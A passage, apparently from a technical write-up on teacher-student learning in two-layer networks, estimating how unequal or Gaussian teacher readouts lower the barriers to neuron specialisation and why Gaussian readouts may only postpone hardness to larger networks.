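Only changing the teacher seems to make specialisation easier. Unequal readouts make the first transition happen earlier and split one large jump into smaller ones. With Gaussian readouts, Barbier and colleagues found no evidence that the problem is hard for standard algorithms, but they call the tests inconclusive and want larger ones.

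The rough estimate for one neuron shows why both the improvement and the doubt are plausible. The gain from aligning a neuron with readout v is proportional to v²dq³, while the entropy loss is still dq²/2, so the barrier height is proportional to d/v⁴. With the four-valued readouts, the barrier for the stronger neurons is about a third as high as with equal readouts. With Gaussian readouts and 75 neurons, the strongest has v ≈ 2.4, and its barrier is about 30 times lower. If escape takes 22,000 steps with equal readouts, which is about exp(10), this neuron has practically no barrier. Once it aligns, it no longer acts as noise on the others, so the next strongest neuron can align more easily.

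But the largest of k Gaussian readouts grows only like √(2 ln k), so the barrier for the strongest neuron still grows like d/(ln k)². If this estimate is right, Gaussian readouts postpone the hardness to larger networks, and tests at d of a few hundred would not detect the hardness. Using Gaussian readouts also changes the problem rather than the sampler, and someone with real data cannot choose the strengths of the features that produced the labels.
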